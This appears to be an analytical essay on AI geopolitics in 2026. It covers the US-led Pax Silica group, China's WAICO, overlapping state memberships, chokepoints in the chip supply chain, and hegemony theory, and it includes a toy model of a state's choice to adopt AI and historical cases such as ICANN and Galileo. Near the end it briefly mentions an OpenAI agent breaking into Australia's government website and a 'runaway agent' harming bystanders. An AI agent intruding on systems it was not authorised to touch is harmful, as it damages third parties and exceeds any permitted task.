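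The EU, Germany and the Netherlands did not sign in San Francisco, so the text on protecting sensitive technology lacks the signatures of the countries where ASML and its optics supplier are based. They may not have been there, since the State Department held the signing at a "Founders Retreat". But the Dutch were already worried in June that Washington would want further limits on ASML's sales to China.

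China's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, responded the next day that AI was "a shared asset of humanity" and that countries should not form "exclusive groupings" (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*).

### China's organisation

China first proposed WAICO at its annual AI conference in Shanghai in 2025 but failed to get formal approval. It tried again a year later, and representatives of 29 countries signed a founding agreement on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and 12 Asian countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July (Fudan University, 2026), bringing the total to at least 36, more than Pax Silica had at the time.

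The agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists its principles, including respect for the UN Charter, "extensive consultation" and a "people-centered approach". The organisation aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". The Chinese state agency's summary does not include voting rules, a budget or any duties for members.

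It is hard to judge what a country like Indonesia gained by joining China's AI organisation without knowing how the organisation makes decisions. If each member has one vote and a majority decides, the others could outvote China. If decisions require consensus, either China or Indonesia could block them. If the secretariat in Shanghai writes the standards and members only discuss them, members will have about as much influence over the standards as Anthropic's foreign customers have over its usage policy.

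China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reported that Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. Even if all 1,000 places a year went to the 35 known signatories other than China, each would get an average of fewer than 30. Another 30 trained people would noticeably help a ministry with three AI specialists, but they would not be enough for any country to build an AI industry. The Shanghai conference also produced two action plans, one on cooperation and development and one on ethics.

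China's best offer is its open-weight models. The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* contrasts the investment and shared controls in Pax Silica with models that anyone can download. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models to American frontier ones, "at least on the margin", according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026). But a government can download the models without joining China's AI organisation. Membership would be worth more if it guaranteed access to future models, particularly since Beijing has been considering limits on foreign access to its leading ones, but the organisation's announced aims do not include such a guarantee.

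The organisation is outside the UN system, but António Guterres gave it some respectability by attending the signing. He told the conference that technology on this scale "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". China promoted the agreement and hosts the headquarters in Shanghai, so the organisation meets that standard only if the other members can overrule China.

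### A letter that Washington may not have sent

In August The Jerusalem Post carried a Reuters report on a draft letter from the State Department to the 35 countries that had signed the AI opportunity statement. The draft warned them that membership of Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It did not name China's organisation, but an American official told Reuters that it was meant to make clear that "you can't have it both ways". Countries that joined both would lose their place in Pax Silica.

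The draft had no date, and Reuters could not find out when the department meant to send it or whether officials would change it first. The department declined to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents". It is unclear whether any government received the letter, so the draft is better evidence of what some officials wanted than of American policy.

The threat is also weaker in practice because Pax Silica gives its members access to shared investment projects but does not guarantee them chips or models. A member that lost its place would mainly lose the chance of future benefits. The phrase "duplicative initiatives" is also vague. Read broadly, it could cover a future international institution like the one the Call for Control proposes, and most of the Call's supporters that matter to Washington are also in Pax Silica.

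American officials were also preparing to cooperate with China. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments would discuss how to warn each other of AI safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems, VOA reported, though the emergency channel they had discussed in September was not yet working. Kazakhstan's foreign minister could reasonably ask why his country's contacts with China were a greater problem than America's, although talking to China about accidents is different from joining a Chinese organisation.

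### Where the memberships overlap

The table shows the known overlaps among the four initiatives. A dash means that no signature is known.

| State | Pax Silica | WAICO | Call for Control | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Finland | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Netherlands | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Norway | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Australia | Yes | – | Yes | – |
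| Germany | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Singapore | Yes | Unconfirmed | Yes | – |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Canada | Observer | – | Yes | Yes |
| Estonia | Observer | – | Yes | – |

The EU is in a similar position to Germany, since it joined Pax Silica and Ursula von der Leyen signed the Call for the Commission. At least one public list counts Singapore as a member of WAICO, but Reuters reported in August that Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both superpowers' groups.

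Most of these governments therefore accept American leadership on supply chains while supporting international rules for frontier AI that Washington opposes, rather than balancing between Washington and Beijing. They have been able to do both because the documents contain different commitments, none of them binding. This would become harder if Pax Silica's working groups turned the AI opportunity statement into a shared policy against regulation.

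### How three countries hedge

Kazakhstan has gone furthest in engaging with both sides. It joined Pax Silica on 26 June, and the State Department promoted the country as the first member in Central Asia and a source of critical minerals. Twenty days later, Kazakhstan signed the Chinese agreement. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev went to Shanghai, praised China's leadership and said that WAICO could become a leading global AI institution, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). In September, Kazakhstan also supported the Call for Control.

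Belonging to both groups makes sense for Kazakhstan, which borders China and Russia and wants American investment. The problem with the draft letter is that expelling Kazakhstan would push away a supplier Washington had recruited in order to depend less on Chinese minerals. Lists of Pax Silica's members still included Kazakhstan in November. Its dual membership will be tested if Pax Silica's members agree on joint export controls, because Kazakhstan would then have to help keep technology from China, which leads the other group.

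Singapore hedges more quietly. It was a founder of Pax Silica and signed in San Francisco, but it also signed the Call for Control. The November chip rule applied to Singapore despite its cooperation with Washington. Its ministers are now negotiating "trusted access" to chips, roughly what the Pax Silica Declaration had promised to try to provide eleven months earlier. Cooperation may have made those talks easier to arrange, but Singapore still had to ask for access separately.

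The Emirates have committed themselves to American hardware and hedge mainly through diplomacy. They belong to Pax Silica and have a bilateral AI partnership with Washington. According to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*, they also proposed a system that would let Washington verify where American AI chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. If the system worked, an Emirati data centre could address the fear behind American chip controls by proving that no Chinese company was renting its processors, and Washington would have less reason to refuse the next shipment.

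But American officials could also use such a system to identify exactly which customers to object to. The Emirates would give up some control over the data centres in exchange for a more reliable supply of chips. They showed by signing the Call for Control that they can still disagree with Washington about international rules, but signing it does not give them another supplier. Of the three countries, they would find it hardest to change sides.

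### What Washington needs from other members

Pax Silica exists because the United States cannot make advanced AI chips alone. In the Netherlands, ASML builds its most advanced chipmaking machines with mirrors from the German company Zeiss. Chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea use those machines with light-sensitive chemicals that come mostly from Japan. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed data to an AI processor fast enough to keep it from idling. The Gulf states offer capital and cheap energy for data centres, and Kazakhstan has minerals. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported that some Indian commentators have described the group as a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain.

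Governments have used some of these chokepoints, but mainly for Washington's purposes. In 2019 the Dutch government, after American lobbying, stopped ASML from sending an extreme ultraviolet machine to a Chinese chipmaker, and ASML still cannot sell that type of machine to China. There is no known case of the Netherlands, Germany, Japan or South Korea withholding chip supplies from the United States to get something in return.

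The closest recent attempt came in March 2025, when the Canadian province of Ontario put a 25% surcharge on the electricity it sold to three American states, in response to Trump's tariffs. Trump threatened to double the tariffs on Canadian steel and aluminium, and within hours Ontario suspended the surcharge in return for a meeting with the commerce secretary. Ontario's neighbours needed its electricity, but Canada's steelmakers could not withstand the doubled tariffs.

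China had more success later that year when it tightened its controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets, weapons and chip-making equipment. Within weeks, Washington agreed to a truce and suspended for a year a rule that had extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. This is good evidence that threatening supplies can change American export policy. But China has a larger domestic market than Japan or South Korea and, unlike them, does not rely on the United States for its defence.

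In September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order giving it powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in Nijmegen that makes simple chips for cars. China retaliated by blocking exports from Nexperia's factory in China. Carmakers in several countries began to run short of chips, and the Dutch suspended the order in November. The case shows that a small state can have legal power over a company while another country controls a later stage of its production.

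### Which threats would be credible

A country's threat to stop supplying a product is most useful if the cutoff would quickly affect the United States and the country could withstand the harm to itself. None of the main products meets both conditions.

ASML could do more immediate damage by refusing to service machines already in use than by withholding new ones, since chipmakers depend on its engineers and spare parts. But this would harm customers in Taiwan and South Korea as well as America, and Washington could stop a factory in San Diego from supplying the light sources for ASML's best machines. Optics offer even less leverage, because Zeiss sells its chip-making mirrors to ASML and a German embargo would hurt the Netherlands first.

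A South Korean embargo on memory would work faster. AI processors are of little use without memory, so deliveries of Nvidia's chips could fall within months. But SK Hynix would lose its most important customer, and the American company Micron, the third large producer, would win some of the business permanently. South Korea would also antagonize the United States, which defends it against North Korea. Japan could threaten to withhold chipmaking chemicals. Chipmakers cannot store some of them for long, which makes the threat more urgent, but the first factories to stop would probably be in Taiwan and South Korea.

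Gulf states cannot cut off energy in the same way, because data centres in California do not run on Emirati power. Abu Dhabi could refuse to host more American data centres or stop investing in them, but this would take years to have an effect, and Abu Dhabi would lose its place in the industry.

The order of the supply chain makes it hard to use as a weapon. Each country mostly supplies another middle power, which then supplies the United States, so a government acting alone would hurt its natural allies before it hurt Washington. Several governments acting together could share the losses, but Taiwan would have to join them or be the first to suffer, and it depends on American protection even more than South Korea does.

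Members can exert leverage more easily by withholding their cooperation. American rules cover many foreign-made products, but Washington still needs Dutch licensing officials, Japanese trade inspectors and Singaporean police to notice when restricted goods are on their way to China. It created Pax Silica partly to get this help. A government that declined to adopt the next American restriction on sales to China would not have to stop any factory or break any contract, and its exporters might even earn more.

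Refusing extra help has risks too, since Washington could respond with tariffs or impose the restriction unilaterally. But it is less provocative than an embargo, and a government can offer the help later in exchange for something specific. For example, the Dutch could agree to tighter controls on servicing Chinese machines if Washington promised 90 days' notice before cutting European hospitals and power companies off from an American model. Japan and South Korea could ask for the same notice in Pax Silica's working group on AI security. Agreeing would constrain the United States little outside an emergency, and it would replace the promise to "endeavor" with one that members could check.

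## Where the comparison with hegemonic power holds and fails

If the Dutch offered tighter export controls in return for notice before a cutoff, Washington would agree only if it valued Dutch cooperation enough to give something up. Scholars of international relations have debated since the 1970s why a dominant state provides anything to others and why they go along with it. The events of 2025 and 2026 fit some of their theories much better than others.

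### Why weaker states follow

The economist Charles Kindleberger argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that the slump of the 1930s was so long and deep because Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy and the United States was unwilling to. A leading country would have kept its market open to other countries' unsold goods, lent abroad when private lenders stopped, and supplied cash to banks in a panic. The resulting stability is close to a public good, because it is hard to exclude any country from it and one country's benefit leaves no less for the others. Small countries have little reason to pay for such a good, so Kindleberger thought a leader had to bear more than its share of the cost.

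Robert Keohane, in *After Hegemony* (1984), accepted that a hegemon makes an international order easier to set up but argued that the order can survive without one. Institutions such as trade rules help governments learn what others are doing and bargain with them. Governments may keep these institutions after the hegemon weakens because building new ones would be harder. Keohane also thought that a theory of hegemony had to explain why weaker states defer to the leader.

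In *Socialization and hegemonic power*, Ikenberry and Kupchan (1990) argue that a hegemon can change other states' incentives through threats and rewards, or change their leaders' beliefs so that they come to see its rules as right. They call the second process socialization and describe three ways it can happen. In persuasion, foreign leaders first adopt the hegemon's ideas, through diplomacy or study abroad, and then change their policies. In external inducement, rewards or threats change the policies first, and the leaders' beliefs change later. In internal reconstruction, the hegemon remakes the other country's institutions itself, as the United States did in occupied Germany and Japan after 1945.

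Ikenberry and Kupchan expected socialization mostly after wars and political crises, and usually following coercion. They also admitted that socialization is hard to prove, because a state that obeys out of fear may behave like one that obeys out of conviction. The difference is easiest to see when the hegemon's material power is declining and other states still follow its rules.

Krasner's 1991 article *Global Communications and National Power* pays more attention to power than to belief. States often agreed that they needed common rules for communications but disagreed about which rules. Several arrangements lay on what economists call the Pareto frontier, where no state could gain from a change unless another lost. Better information cannot settle a dispute over which of these arrangements to choose, and in Krasner's account the distribution of power determined the choice.

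Weak states did better when strong states could not act alone. One country's radio transmitters can interfere with another's, so governments had to negotiate rules for sharing the spectrum. But a satellite can photograph a country without that country's help. Governments that wanted a right to refuse such photography therefore had little to bargain with, and no common regime for these satellites emerged.

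In *Ruling the World* (2000), Gruber explains why a state might freely join an arrangement that leaves it worse off than before. If the states that benefit can go ahead without it, staying out no longer preserves its old situation. Gruber calls this ability to proceed without others "go-it-alone power". One of Gruber's cases is the North American Free Trade Agreement. After the United States and Canada signed their own trade agreement in 1988, Mexico had to worry that investors would prefer Canada. Rosecrance, reviewing the book in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, praised its insight into why states join institutions that balance-of-power thinking would have them avoid, but rejected Gruber's explanation for why states now do less to counterbalance the strongest.

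Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, trace power to the networks that carry money, data and goods. Companies build these networks for profit, and the networks tend to centralise around a few hubs because newcomers prefer to connect to whoever already has the most connections. A state with authority over a hub can observe what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"), provided it also has laws and agencies that allow it to give the hub orders.

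One of their two main examples is SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels through which banks send each other payment instructions. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977, and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries did by 2016. In 2012, under American pressure, the EU made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks. Restoring the connection became one of Iran's main demands in the nuclear talks.

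### An illustration of the choice to adopt

A simple example with invented numbers shows how these ideas fit together. Suppose a state is deciding whether to build its hospitals and ministries around the leading country's AI system. Let p be the chance that the leader cuts it off, b the benefit if access continues, c the loss if access ends, and o the value of the state's best alternative. The state adopts the system if

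(1 − p)b − pc > o

which is the same as p < (b − o) / (b + c). With b = 10, c = 20 and o = 2, it adopts only if p is below 8/30, or about 0.27. The loss is larger than the benefit here because a hospital that reorganises its work around a model and then loses it overnight may be worse off than one that never started.

| Situation | b | c | o | Adopts if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 20 | 2 | 0.27 |
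| Switching is easier | 10 | 5 | 2 | 0.53 |
| The alternative is better | 10 | 20 | 5 | 0.17 |
| Benefit and loss both double | 20 | 40 | 2 | 0.30 |
| Competitors have already adopted | 10 | 20 | −4 | 0.47 |

If easier switching cuts the loss from 20 to 5, the state will accept about twice as much risk. The state can make switching easier by keeping a second supplier ready, and the leader can help by promising notice before a cutoff. A leader that wants customers therefore has a selfish reason to make its system easy to leave. If the state has a better alternative, it gains less from adopting the leader's system and will accept less risk.

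Winter-Levy expects national security agencies to push for tighter restrictions on distribution once models have cyber and military capabilities far beyond those of Mythos. Access would then become both more valuable and more likely to be lost. Doubling both b and c, as in the fourth row, raises the limit only to 0.30. As long as the loss is twice the benefit, the limit stays below one third, however valuable the system becomes.

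In the last row, which adds Gruber's argument, the state's competitors have all adopted the system and are taking the state's business, so the value of staying out falls from 2 to −4. The state now accepts a risk of up to 0.47. If p is 0.4, it adopts, and its expected result is −2. Nobody forced it to join, and −2 is better than −4, but it is worse off than before the others adopted, when it had 2.

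In practice, no government knows p, the chance of another cutoff. The June cutoff is the only one of its kind so far, and Washington lifted it within weeks. The chance also varies by country and can change with an election.

### What the theories get right

The record supports the claim that weaker states adapt when staying out would leave them worse off. Within two days of the November chip rule, Singapore and Malaysia had offered to help Washington or told their companies to comply. The EU joined Pax Silica less than two weeks after Europeans lost access to Mythos, without a guarantee against another cutoff. Both responses fit Gruber's theory, because the rule and the group would have gone ahead without Singapore, Malaysia or the EU.

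There is much less evidence that Washington has changed what these governments believe. Australia signed an American statement in favour of light regulation, then promised binding rules for frontier developers five months later. Canada's AI minister praised Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos before his country had access. He may have been convinced, or he may have been courteous to a company whose product he wanted. Ikenberry and Kupchan warned that the two look the same from outside. Internal reconstruction is almost absent. The closest case is the reported American request to apply US law in a Philippine industrial zone, which Manila said it refused.

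The best candidate for socialization is the frontier safety framework, which spread from developers to the EU's rules. The EU Code kept its own limit on acceptable risk after Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, which is good evidence that the EU believes in the rule. But the idea came from companies, and Washington opposed the Code, so this is hardly a case of an American government spreading its values. The EU was also making rules itself, with a market large enough to make a Brussels effect possible.

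Chokepoints have given the United States more power over AI than Farrell and Newman found it had over the internet in 2019. They wrote that Washington could use American technology companies to monitor foreigners but lacked suitable institutions for making those companies cut off other states. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law for that purpose, though lawyers dispute whether it had the authority. The November chip rule lets Washington both restrict access and monitor users, since it requires licences and makes data centres reveal their customers.

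Switching AI models is easier than leaving SWIFT, which helps the weaker side. A bank has to use the messaging service that other banks use, so leaving alone is nearly pointless. A hospital in Lyon does not need the same model as a hospital in Osaka, so it can change suppliers on its own. Farrell and Newman point out that oil is hard to use as a weapon because there are many sellers and no single point of control. The market for AI behind the frontier is similar, but buyers of frontier models and advanced chips have far fewer sellers to choose from.

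### Access that a government or a company can end

Critics of the comparison with hegemony can point to at least six differences. The most obvious is that someone can cut off access to a frontier model. Mythos users need an account with the provider, whereas countries can benefit from open sea lanes or a stable currency without one. Frontier models are therefore not public goods in Kindleberger's sense. The software fixes from Project Glasswing are closer to public goods, because anyone can install them.

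However, hegemons have often attached conditions to what they provided. During the Suez crisis of 1956, the United States blocked Britain's access to International Monetary Fund money until Britain agreed to withdraw its troops from Egypt. Iranian banks lost access to SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments. These cases answer most of the objection. The ability to cut others off counts against the view of a hegemon as a provider of public goods, but it fits Farrell and Newman's theory of weaponized interdependence well.

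The cutoff in June 2026 was unusually fast and broad. Disconnecting Iran's banks took a campaign in Washington and a decision by the EU, and the target was an adversary. The June letter took effect within a day, but it hit allies and even Americans, because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. A government that could target a cutoff more precisely would have less to lose by ordering one, so the danger to follower states could grow as companies get better at checking who their customers are.

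A second objection is that theories of hegemony are about states, while the actor here may be a company. Anthropic chose the first users of Mythos by itself, and no government told OpenAI what its usage policy should permit. But companies have long helped hegemons exercise power. The East India Company governed much of India until the British crown took over in 1858, and private businesses built most of the hubs that Farrell and Newman describe.

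Joint ownership of SWIFT protected its member banks from a competitor but not from the states with authority over the cooperative. In the early 1970s, First National City Bank of New York, now Citibank, was developing its own message system and hoped other banks would adopt it. European banks and its American competitors feared depending on that system, so they founded SWIFT as a cooperative in 1973, and it sent its first message in 1977. But as more banks joined, SWIFT became more useful to governments as a means of punishment.

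A frontier developer can still act independently of its government. Anthropic refused some of the American military's demands and ended up in court against it. Either the company or the government can therefore end a foreign state's access. Suppose that, in the illustration, each has a 15% chance of doing so, and that the two risks are independent. The combined chance is 1 − 0.85 × 0.85, or about 28%. This exceeds the state's limit of 27%, although the state would have accepted either risk alone. An agreement with Washington would address only the risk that the government ends access.

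### A leader that rejects global rules, and leads that may be short

After 1945 the United States promoted a set of principles for the whole non-communist world. Ikenberry and Kupchan describe how it helped persuade European leaders to move away from colonialism and economic nationalism. In 2026 the US government rejected global governance of AI, and because it refuses to propose common rules, it does not look much like a hegemon spreading its norms.

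Yet Washington does spread rules, through export licences, bilateral deals and groups that it leads. A Malaysian data centre has to follow the chip rule whether or not the UN has discussed it. Washington also promotes light regulation abroad, which is itself a norm. The United States has kept out of a global body before. President Woodrow Wilson's ideas influenced the Treaty of Versailles, but the Senate refused to ratify it and the United States never joined the League of Nations. Kindleberger's complaint about the years that followed was that the United States had the means to lead and declined.

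This differs from the America of 1945, but not from every hegemon. Ikenberry and Kupchan argue that socialization makes control easier, because leaders who share the hegemon's values need fewer threats and rewards. If Washington doesn't offer principles that others can accept as their own, it will have to keep relying on inspections and licences to secure compliance, and foreign officials will have little reason to do more than the rules require.

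A fourth difference is how quickly the leading model changes. Britain's navy was the strongest in the world for about a century. On Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, OpenAI's GPT-4 was at or near the top for about a year until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in March 2024. Over the next 12 months, models from OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI all took first place. Users' votes are a rough measure of ability, but few people would dispute that the lead kept changing. A government that builds its services around the best model may find within months that a better one is available.

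All of those companies are American, though. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had been an average of seven months behind the American frontier since 2023, with a gap ranging from four to 14 months. Short leads between American companies therefore weaken each company's position much more than they weaken the United States'. They help a foreign buyer in a dispute with one developer, but they help little against an order from Washington that covers several.

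Seven months is also a short lead for a country, which limits what Washington can gain by withholding a model. Tran cites estimates that open models trail closed ones by five to 12 months, so for many uses a cutoff mostly delays access to a comparable model. Some standards also outlast the model they came with. Programmers still use Anthropic's protocol for connecting models to other software, although most models that use it now are newer than the protocol. Keohane's argument about institutions applies here too, since people keep a common standard when replacing it would be more trouble than it is worth.

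### What followers cannot check, and harm they did not choose

A government can read a trade agreement before signing it, but it can't inspect a model's behaviour in the same way. Tran gives the example of an image classifier that labelled huskies as wolves when there was snow in the background. Such a model might pass every test that used photographs taken in summer. Methods meant to explain a model's answers do not solve the problem, because they can contradict one another about the same answer. A follower may therefore adopt a developer's mistakes or political preferences without knowing it.

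Tran answers that regulators have handled this problem before with medicines, often approving drugs without fully understanding how they worked. They relied on clinical trials, approval in stages, monitoring after the drugs went on sale, and compensation for people harmed. Governments could test AI in similar ways. A follower could find out that a model gives bad advice in Swahili, for example, without understanding its inner workings.

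The comparison with medicine works well for a model that runs on the government's own computers, because the model stays the same until somebody changes it. It works less well for a model that customers use over the internet, because the developer can replace the model overnight, while a drug company can't change the pills already in a patient's cupboard. A health ministry would have to repeat its tests after every update, and it would need a contract requiring the developer to announce updates. Followers in earlier orders also depended on things they could not check. West Germany could not test whether the United States would fight a nuclear war to defend it, but it could see the American troops on its territory, and those troops would have been hard to replace unnoticed.

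The last difference concerns states that never adopted the system. Choosing not to buy a model from OpenAI does not protect a government from an OpenAI agent that breaks into its website, as Australia's experience showed. Nor does it protect a bank from criminals who use a stolen model. In the illustration, this harm can appear as a cost h that the state suffers whatever it decides:

(1 − p)b − pc − h > o − h

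The harm term, h, cancels out, so we can't infer from a state's decision to adopt the technology how much harm the state thinks it does. A country can rationally buy American AI and still believe that it should not exist. Many of the governments that signed the Call for Control were also seeking better access to frontier models, and the example suggests that these two positions were consistent. If adopting the system helps with defence, as access to Mythos helped its users find their own security flaws, then h is smaller for adopters, and the danger gives states a reason to buy the system.

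Earlier leaders harmed bystanders as well. When the Federal Reserve raised interest rates sharply after 1979 to reduce American inflation, it made the debts of Mexico and Brazil much harder to repay. In 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific hit a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. The outcry over fallout helped bring about the 1963 treaty in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere.

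Harm to outsiders is therefore not new, but most theories of hegemony don't help with it because they are meant to explain why states join an order or obey it. Krasner's article is more useful. A country hit by fallout or a runaway agent is like the country below the satellite, because the activity affecting it can go on without its consent. Governments can criticise such an activity in public, and they can bargain better if they control something it needs, such as the land and electricity for a data centre.

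### Internet names and satellite navigation

In two earlier cases, the United States controlled a technology that most of the world used, and other governments tried to change this. One was the internet's naming system, which turns website names into numerical computer addresses. Somebody has to keep its master list of endings such as .com and .fr. In the 1990s Jon Postel, an American engineer with a leading role in running the system, planned a global institution to oversee it, with help from the International Telecommunication Union. According to Farrell and Newman, the American government made him back down by threatening criminal sanctions.

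In 1998 the job of managing the internet's domain name system went to a new private non-profit in California, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN). Its contract with the Commerce Department gave the US government an implicit veto. Farrell and Newman think the veto was mainly meant to stop other governments or the UN from taking control, not for routine interference.

Other governments objected for years. In 2005 the EU seemed ready to join non-democratic states in asking for a more conventional international organisation. The US government resisted strongly, and a UN summit in Tunis that November produced only an annual forum for discussion. Pressure rose again in 2012, and Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance the following year made the arrangement harder to defend. The contract ended on 1 October 2016, 18 years after ICANN was founded.

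The challengers got part of what they wanted. The Commerce Department lost its veto, but no UN body replaced it. Governments advise ICANN through a committee, and ICANN's board can reject their advice. ICANN is still a Californian corporation subject to American courts, but it has shown some independence. After Russia's 2022 invasion, Ukraine asked ICANN to disable Russia's top-level domains, such as .ru. ICANN refused because it saw its job as keeping the internet working for everyone.

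Other countries could not easily solve this problem by building their own system. Everyone needs the same list of names, because a competing list would send people to different websites under the same address. In Krasner's terms, countries all preferred a common list to none and were arguing about who should control it. Washington also had a reason to be careful, since a cutoff could have driven others to make their own list.

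Europe had more freedom in satellite navigation, because a second system can operate alongside the first. The American military built GPS and let civilians use it for free, but until 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, with errors of up to about 100 metres. In February 1999 the European Commission proposed a civilian system, Galileo, so that Europe would not have to depend on a foreign military for a service its transport would increasingly need.

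The US government disliked Europe's plan to build Galileo, its own satellite navigation system. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, warned European defense ministers in a letter that Galileo's signals could interfere with a new military GPS signal. EU governments approved the project the following March anyway. The two sides settled the dispute in 2004. The Europeans changed their signal so that American forces could jam Galileo on a battlefield without jamming their own military GPS signal, and both sides agreed to make their civilian signals work together.

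Private investors were supposed to pay for much of Galileo, but their consortium collapsed in 2007 and the EU had to cover the cost, which eventually reached about €10 billion. Galileo began service in December 2016, almost 18 years after the Commission's proposal and eight years later than planned. Europe now has its own system, and most new phones use it together with GPS, which makes both more useful.

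Europe may also have gained something before Galileo worked. Washington stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in May 2000, 15 months after the Commission's proposal, and in 2007 it announced that its next generation of satellites would not be able to degrade the signal. Galileo was probably only part of the reason, because the United States had already promised in 1996 to end the practice within ten years. But the timing fits the idea that a credible alternative can improve a follower's terms while it is still being built. In the illustration, such an alternative would lower p before it raised o.

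This is a reason for South Korea, Japan and the EU to continue their AI programmes even if they never catch up. But what drivers needed from a satellite hardly changed between 1999 and 2016, so Galileo could arrive eight years late and still be useful. Developers replace frontier models within months, and Washington would have little reason to offer better terms because of a rival model that was always several years away.
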